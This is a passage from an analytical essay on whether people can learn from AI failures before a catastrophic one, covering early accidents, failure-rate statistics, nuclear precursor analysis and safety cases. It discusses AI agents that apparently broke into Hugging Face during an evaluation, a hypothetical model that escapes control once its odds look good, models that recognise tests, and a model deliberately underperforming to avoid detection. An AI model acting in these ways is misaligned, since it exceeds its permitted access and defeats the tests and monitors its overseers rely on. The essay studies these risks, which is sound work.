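Foresters also burn undergrowth deliberately in mild weather instead of waiting for accidental fires, much as evaluators provoke a model's failures in a test environment. Both methods provide some of the benefit of an early failure with less damage, as long as the failure stays contained. Containment failed in 2022, when burns set by the Forest Service started New Mexico's largest recorded wildfire, and when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation.

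### Would an early accident change anything?

Nobody has measured q for AI. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider accidents one of the more plausible routes to a worldwide ban on developing more powerful AI. They imagine a safety technology that stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody intervenes, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the technology and destroys humanity.

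This story assumes that nobody reacts to the attack on the city, which in the worked example's terms sets r to zero. That seems too pessimistic for such an obvious near miss, and the paper accepts elsewhere that a near-accident might be enough to bring about a ban.

They expect an accident to be more likely to lead to a ban if it is large, if AI clearly caused it, and if developers could not easily have avoided it by adjusting the system. The precedents are mixed. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships. Three Mile Island injured nobody but made reactors harder to build in the United States, where utilities had already begun cancelling them before the accident. Cars, however, kill more than a million people a year and have not been banned. The attack on Hugging Face clearly involved AI, but the companies treated the problem as one they could fix, and most of their pauses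 lasted only weeks.

Competition between developers could also keep q low. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build AI as capable as people in most fields. In the model, a warning shot alone is unlikely to change the race, and it can speed the race up if competitors rate their own prospects above their rivals'. A warning shot helps only if governments respond by changing what competitors stand to gain or lose, for instance by making them liable for the damage.

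An early accident might still be more useful than a late one, because a ban becomes harder to accept as people come to depend on AI in their work and daily lives. Similarly, a city becomes harder to move once people have built it behind a levee.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh doubts that anyone could rely on accidents in a way that is both effective and morally acceptable. The accident would have to be bad enough to produce a ban but not so bad that it threatened humanity's survival, and that would depend largely on luck. A regulator who kept the rules loose in the hope of such an accident would also be using its victims merely as a means of protecting others. Some dangers also come without early warning. Before a financial crisis, for example, banks can run down their reserves for years without failing, because they can borrow from one another. She suggests testing how well whole systems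 withstand shocks, as central banks now do with stress tests.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answer that they want people to make use of accidents that happen anyway, not to cause or allow them. That distinction is real, but their original paper blurs it by saying that people who take this strategy seriously may have reason to prefer holding companies liable after an accident to licensing them beforehand, while noting that liability is less likely to prevent accidents.

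### Halting the climb

Critics of the climbing argument point out that halting development is also a safety measure, and the one that many people who fear AI want most. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called in 2023 for a shutdown of advanced AI development. Persuading the climber to come down does not make her fall from higher up, so the third premise is false of a halt, and the argument applies only to measures that let development continue. Cappelen and colleagues themselves list a ban on certain kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware among the policies that might follow from their argument.

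Another objection is that companies may keep building more powerful models even without the safety measure. They are already doing so without an alignment method that they know will work. If they would also continue after an early accident, withholding the measure would add that accident without preventing the late one. In the worked example, q would be 0 and the loss would be 110 instead of 100.

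The third premise is partly a prediction about how developers will use any extra safety, so developers can make it false. A company could add a safeguard and still keep the release date and capability level it had planned without one. That would be like giving the climber chalk on condition that she goes no higher. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne doubt that such restraint would last, because developers whose systems were safe have so far gone on to make them more powerful. A rule enforced by a regulator would be harder to abandon than a company's own promise, but it would have to cover competitors too.

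## What can be learned when the first failure would be catastrophic?

People can learn from an early failure only if they survive it and can still change what they do. After the Lusaka crash, inspectors found cracks in 38 other aircraft in time to deal with them. If the first serious failure of an AI system killed everyone, or permanently took control away from people, nobody could apply the lesson.

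### The first critical try

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. With such risks, he wrote, there is "no opportunity to learn from errors", so people have to foresee the danger and pay to prevent it. By contrast, they have learned from disasters such as Chernobyl, Bhopal and two world wars, because humanity as a whole recovered.

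Bostrom's first example of a man-made existential risk is the test of the first atomic bomb in 1945. Some physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They could not safely test this, so they relied on calculations, which showed that the reaction would die out. Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because people have to act on what they know at the time.

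Eliezer Yudkowsky applies this reasoning to AI, arguing that developers must make a dangerously powerful system safe on the "first critical try". *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes a version of the argument from his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In this version, an AI system is at first too weak to kill everyone or to stop its developers from changing its goals, but later it could do both. Developers can test their ideas only in the first period, but they need those ideas to work in the second.

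The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why testing cannot fully establish that an AI system is safe, a problem he calls "generalization without room for mistakes". At some point developers may put a system in a position where it could seize control, and trust it not to. To test this directly, they would have to give the system a real opportunity, and if it failed, the disaster would already be happening. They can test safely with a fake or harmless opportunity, but then they have to assume that the system would behave the same way with a real one.

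He does not think the problem is hopeless. He is confident that his best friend, who has never had the chance to kill him, would not take it. Engineers also landed people on the Moon on the first attempt. An AI system needs to behave safely only in the dangerous situations it will actually meet, and doing so once is evidence that the developers' methods work.

But AI is harder to predict than a friend. Developers may be unable to tell whether an AI system has behaved well on a complicated task, and even when they can tell, they may be unable to get it to behave well. They cannot convincingly stage some situations, such as a world in which someone has cured cancer. The system may be trying to mislead them, and they understand little of how it works inside. Fewer tests remain safe as systems become more capable; for example, a system that is good enough at manipulation is dangerous even to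 talk to.

### The defence of trial and error

Four days after the accident at Three Mile Island began, the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Trial Without Error* (1979) that demanding proof of safety in advance can make people less safe. "Trial without error is no trial at all," he wrote. The steam engine would never have passed such a test. First models are rarely reliable, and engineers improve later ones by learning what went wrong. A society that tries to guard against every imaginable danger may also have too few resources left to deal with dangers nobody imagined.

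Wildavsky called preventing harm "anticipation" and recovering from it "resilience". In *Searching for Safety*, he preferred resilience unless people can both predict the danger well and know what to do about it, according to Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*. Wildavsky held that a whole system stays safe because its parts take risks. For example, if one bakery tries a new oven and goes bankrupt, the town can still buy bread and other bakers learn from the mistake.

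That reasoning works only if the damage stays within the part that took the risk. Wildavsky wrote in his letter that a resilient energy policy would still guard against the most likely or most dangerous evils, and according to the abstract of *Searching for Safety*, society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. He and Bostrom therefore disagree less about whether to prevent some dangers in advance than about how many.

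His rule is hard to apply to AI catastrophe. People cannot predict the danger well and do not know a reliable remedy, so under the rule they should rely on resilience, but resilience is useless if nobody recovers.

Short also objected that people discover many hazards through scientific study and public health monitoring, not by trying things and suffering the consequences. He thought Wildavsky paid too little attention to fairness, because the people who suffer from an error are often not those who gained from the trial. With AI, a company could gain from a trial whose failure harmed people who had never used its products.

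### What a clean record proves

Developers can at least count the trials that went well. Suppose a system has a probability p of failing in each trial and that the trials are independent. The probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this equal to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the solution is very close to:

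p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 0.3 per cent. If the true rate were higher, 1,000 clean trials would have had less than a 5 per cent chance. The table shows how many failures each bound would allow in 10 million later uses of the system.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures allowed in 10 million uses |
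|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | About 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | About 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | About 300 |
| 3 million | 0.0001%, or one in a million | About 10 |

Ten failures in 10 million uses would be excellent for a system that books restaurants, but intolerable if each failure could kill thousands of people.

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss the usual requirement that critical systems on airliners cause fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

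Nobody can show by testing alone that software has only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, calculates that testers running one copy of such software would wait about 1.14 million years, on average, to see a single failure. With 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years, and one failure would be too little evidence for a good estimate of the failure rate.

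Finding and fixing faults does not shorten the required testing enough, because testers tend to find the faults that cause the most frequent errors first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so engineers need another long run without failures to trust the repaired program. AI developers have a similar problem because they retrain and replace their models every few months. Trials of the old model provide some evidence about the new one, but developers cannot simply pool them with trials of the new model.

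There is a rough way to see how far a clean record reaches into the future. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, a system that has run for t hours without failing has this probability of running for another s hours:

t / (t + s)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only a 1 in 11 chance of lasting another 10,000. Engineers who have other reasons to trust the system can start from a more favourable assumption, but much of their confidence then comes from those reasons rather than from the operating record.

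AI developers can run trials much faster than aircraft engineers. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts in 2026, so collecting three million clean trials is a realistic goal. Making those trials independent and representative of real use is harder. Littlewood and Strigini stress that testers can predict reliability only in conditions like those they tested, and that the same program can be much more reliable for one user than for another.

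Suppose a tenth of the situations an AI system encounters in real use are unlike any test, because they give it an opportunity too dangerous to recreate in one. Three million trials without a failure would bound the failure rate in the other nine-tenths at one in a million, but would provide no direct evidence about the remaining tenth. The same problem arises when a model recognises tests, however many trials its developers run.

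### Learning from precursors

An organisation that cannot wait for an accident to learn from can count the events that could have led to one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has done this since 1979 in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. When a pump fails or a plant loses outside power, analysts model the plant with the failed equipment treated as certain to fail and everything else given its usual probability of failure. They then calculate how likely the event was to damage the reactor core. The NRC calls an event a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

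The advantage shows up in a simple example. Suppose a group of plants has two precursors a year that only one last barrier keeps from becoming accidents, and that this barrier fails 1 time in 100. The expected accident rate is:

2 × 0.01 = 0.02 accidents a year

Suppose a group of plants averages one accident every 50 years. The plants would have an 82 per cent chance of getting through ten years without one. From ten accident-free years alone, analysts would calculate an upper bound of 3/10, or 0.3 accidents a year, which is 15 times the true rate. In the same period they would see about 20 precursors, events that become accidents if a safety barrier fails. That is enough to estimate the precursor rate to within about a factor of two, and they can estimate the barrier's failure rate separately by testing it.

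The barrier's failure rate has to apply during a precursor, which may be when the barrier is weakest. Suppose 1 precursor in 20 has a cause that also disables the last barrier, such as a fire that burns through both sets of cables. The probability that a precursor becomes an accident is then:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595

With two precursors a year, this gives about 0.12 accidents a year, or about one every eight years instead of one every 50. Routine tests of the barrier would not reveal this, because they do not include a cable fire. The accident record might not reveal it soon either, since the plants would still have about a 30 per cent chance of going ten years without an accident.

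Such failures can accumulate quickly, as they did on 9 June 1985 at Davis-Besse, the plant that had the stuck valve in 1977. A main pump supplying water to the steam generators stopped. According to *Your Book Review*, an essay about a history of nuclear risk assessment, the plant had twelve separate equipment malfunctions in the next twenty minutes, several of them with a common cause. Anyone who had multiplied twelve small probabilities together would have considered this practically impossible. The main and backup water supplies both stopped, and operators could not restart them from the control room, but they went to the equipment itself and restored the water in time.

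Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe humanity's protection against AI in similar terms, as four layers of which only one needs to hold. Powerful AI might prove too hard to build, people might ban it, it might have safe goals, or people might detect and disable dangerous systems. If each layer independently had a 50 per cent chance of failing, all four would fail about 6 per cent of the time. But a race between companies could prevent a ban and make developers rush the work on goals and detection. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a race that defeats those three layers together, and each layer still has a 50 per cent chance of failing overall. The chance that all four fail then rises to about 12 per cent.

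AI companies could still use the NRC's method. An agent that gets online without permission is a clear precursor, and OpenAI had seen several before the attack on Hugging Face. But the companies would struggle to estimate how likely the remaining barriers are to fail. Unlike a cooling pump, an agent that cannot use one route may search for another, so a failure rate measured on last year's model may be much too low for this year's.

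### What survivors may fail to see

Records of past disasters may also mislead people. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that survivors will tend to underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that could have killed them, because nobody can find evidence on their own planet of a disaster that wiped out all its observers.

To see how this could happen, imagine 1,000 planets that each had an even chance of a huge asteroid impact, and suppose that such an impact kills everyone 90 per cent of the time. About 500 planets escape an impact. Of the 500 that are hit, 50 still have inhabitants. If the inhabitants of the 550 surviving planets study their past, only 50, or 9 per cent, will find an impact, although the true chance was 50 per cent. In general, if a catastrophe has probability P and kills everyone with probability Q, the share of survivors who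 find one in their past is:

P(1 − Q) / (1 − PQ)

The closer Q is to 1, the fewer survivors find any sign of the danger.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), denies that this biases people's estimates. The dispute is about what people may infer from being alive. Suppose the inhabitants of a planet with no sign of an impact want to know whether the chance of one was 50 per cent or 10 per cent. Of 1,000 planets with the higher chance, 500 have living inhabitants and no sign of an impact, compared with 900 of 1,000 planets with the lower chance. The absence of an impact therefore favours the lower chance by 9 to 5.

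The shadow appears if the inhabitants take their own survival for granted. They then compare only surviving planets, of which 91 per cent have a clean record at the higher risk and 99 per cent at the lower, so a clean record seems to be almost no evidence of which risk they face. But survival is also more common at the lower risk, where 910 planets survive, than at the higher, where 550 do. If the inhabitants count that too, the evidence again favours the lower risk by 9 to 5, and the supposed bias disappears.

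Thomas's view seems right for this simple case, where the inhabitants have no good reason to ignore their own survival. Philosophers disagree about when people may treat their own existence as evidence, so harder cases remain open. Even without an anthropic shadow, the absence of a rare disaster is weak evidence that the risk is low. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but those 81 years only put an upper bound of about 3.7 per cent on the annual chance of such use.

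People can partly avoid the dispute by using evidence that does not depend on their survival. Craters on the Moon record impacts whether or not anyone on Earth lived through a similar one. The shadow also matters less for near misses that stopped well short of killing everyone, which is another reason to collect data on precursors.

### Will smaller AI failures come first?

Barnett and colleagues reject the claim that developers get only one try. They run an AI company, so they have an interest in the answer, but their argument deserves a reply. They write that most technologies improve gradually, and that AI systems will pass through a long middle stage in which they can resist control in some circumstances but not others. They say Microsoft is already in such a position, since nobody could easily shut it down but it could not take over the world. They expect developers to be able to observe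 and correct problems during this stage. They argue that this approach has worked so far, since language models became much easier to control from GPT-1 to GPT-5 as OpenAI released versions and fixed what went wrong.

They also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares make no testable predictions about present systems. If good behaviour might always be pretence, no observation of a well-behaved model can count against the theory. They compare this reasoning to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone.

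The complaint is reasonable, but harm may not grow gradually even if ability does. Suppose an AI system would try to escape its developers' control only if it judged its chance of success to be above 90 per cent. Three successive versions judge the chance to be 10, 40 and 70 per cent, and all behave well. The next version judges it to be 92 per cent and tries to escape. The system's ability has grown steadily, but its developers have seen no small failures to learn from.

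This example requires every copy of the system to judge its chances well and wait. If one run in 100,000 overestimated its chances, a company with a million runs would face about ten premature attempts. These would give the company time to react, provided its monitors recognised them. But copies of the same model may share the same good judgement, in which case none of them would act early.

The incidents of 2026 partly support both sides. OpenAI's agents set off alarms weeks before they reached Hugging Face, so smaller failures did come first, as Barnett and colleagues would expect. But an early failure and a repair did not stop the agents. Later warning signs may also be harder to read, because GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor.

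As far as anyone can tell, those agents were also trying to complete their tasks. A company that learns to stop such agents learns something useful about isolation and monitoring, but it may learn much less about a system that hides a long-term goal, because the two failures would have different mechanisms. Minor injuries at BP's refinery were poor guides to the risk of explosions for the same reason.

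The dispute would be easier to judge if people made predictions in advance. Carlsmith suggests studying, under safe conditions, changes that resemble the move to dangerous conditions. For example, developers could write down how they expect a stronger model to behave when it first believes that it has administrator access, then test it with a harmless imitation of that access. If they predicted several such steps correctly, they would have some reason to trust their understanding at the next step, while repeated surprises would be a reason not to take it. The results could provide some evidence against either pessimists or optimists, although a system that recognized the imitation could still defeat the test.

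### The case for resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want society to prepare for AI failures without assuming anyone can predict the worst ones. They expect people to adopt powerful AI over decades, as they did electricity. They argue that an AI system will have to prove reliable in less critical work long before a company lets it make important decisions. A system that badly misunderstands instructions would fail first in that earlier work.

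They prefer defences that work whatever the source of an attack. Email filters and browser warnings, for instance, stop fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI system wrote them. They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few companies, partly because everyone would then depend on the same few systems, and a single flaw could affect everyone. Engineers use different designs for backup equipment because of the same concern about common causes of failure.

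Their case is strong for harms that are serious but limited. Hospitals that can run on paper for a week will cope better with any computer failure, even if the forecasts about AI are wrong. The case is weaker for a failure that prevents recovery. Their argument also depends on people controlling how much access AI systems get. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had access that nobody had meant to give them, and they got it during a test, before any customer had judged them reliable.

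Resilience and prevention often involve the same work. Fixing software flaws quickly, for example, limits what a hacker or an escaped agent can do. The disagreement between the two approaches matters most when a company wants to run a system whose failure might be irreversible, because somebody then has to decide whether to allow the trial at all.

### Staged deployment

Releasing a system in steps can partly substitute for a full trial. Suppose a fault causes a failure in 1 of every 100,000 sessions, and a company expects 10 million sessions a day. If it releases the system to 1 per cent of users, it will have 100,000 sessions on the first day and a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure. A full release would cause about 100 failures that day. With the smaller release, the company can stop after one or two failures, as long as somebody notices them and each does limited harm.

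Releasing a system to more users in stages does little against a failure that is catastrophic the first time. One session could be enough to cause it, and a smaller release only delays it. Increasing the system's permissions in stages helps more. For instance, developers could let an agent read files before letting it change them, and change files before letting it run programs on other machines. Each stage limits what the system could do if its developers were wrong about it.

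Carlsmith points out that developers also get only one try at each later step. Success at the first step does not guarantee success at the next, because a more powerful system will have new options. But it is evidence about the developers' methods, and if the safe system can help with research, that system may make later steps safer.

### Calculation and simulation

Before the atomic test of 1945, physicists relied on a calculation because they could not risk finding out by trial, and the calculation was right. Nine years later, weapon designers at the same laboratory expected a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because a form of lithium they had assumed would stay inert took part in the reaction. Fallout harmed Pacific islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Both calculations concerned nuclear reactions in conditions nobody had produced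 before, and nobody could have told from the physicists' confidence alone which calculation had left something out.

AI developers do not have an equivalent of nuclear physics, so they rely more on simulated situations. Carlsmith notes that experiments on people are slow, expensive and subject to ethical limits, while researchers can run an AI system through a vast range of situations at computer speed. When they find bad behaviour, they can change one detail at a time to isolate its cause. He thinks AI systems may soon be tested far more than people are before being trusted with dangerous responsibilities.

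However, a simulation can include only what its designers thought of. In tests after the Lusaka crash, Boeing's stabiliser held with a pin removed but broke when engineers cut it where the real crack had grown. Unlike aircraft, AI systems may also act differently if they believe a situation is simulated. Simulations therefore give stronger evidence of what an AI system can do than of what it would choose to do.

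### Safety cases

A safety case combines all this evidence in one argument. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe it in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context. Its writers identify what could go wrong, explain how they have reduced each risk and justify the risk that remains. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks.

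When nobody can fully test a system, the main benefit of a safety case is that it makes the assumptions visible. A developer might cite three million passed tests as evidence that a model will not sabotage its work. In a proper safety case, the developer would also have to explain why those tests resemble real use and why the model could not have recognised them as tests. Reviewers would then know where to concentrate their criticism.

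Feakins and colleagues think most AI safety cases fall short of this. Many cover only the decision to release a finished model, and in effect rest on its developers' failure to find anything wrong with it. Aircraft makers instead argue that a plane is safe by pointing to decisions throughout its design that make a crash less likely, with tests as one part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues also criticise a published AI example for offering evidence for the claim "this AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack" without an argument linking the two.

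A safety case can become "paper safety", a formality that confirms what everyone already believed. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's recent safety case had missed the danger that probably caused the fire. The people preparing it had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

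The strongest safety case for an AI system is currently that it is too weak to cause a catastrophe, since this does not depend on its motives. That argument will fail as models improve, and developers may not notice if a model can deliberately do badly on tests of its ability. Astra could do this when OpenAI told it to avoid detection. Developers can then argue that their controls would contain a hostile system, and they can test this by having a red team or another model attack those controls. If neither argument holds, they have to rely on the system's motives, which they cannot test both safely and directly.

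A safety case is useful at that point only if someone outside the company can reject it. A reviewer who shared OpenAI's doubts about how rigorous AI safety cases can be today might have to refuse permission for a training run, and the company would lose money, even though no test had found anything wrong.
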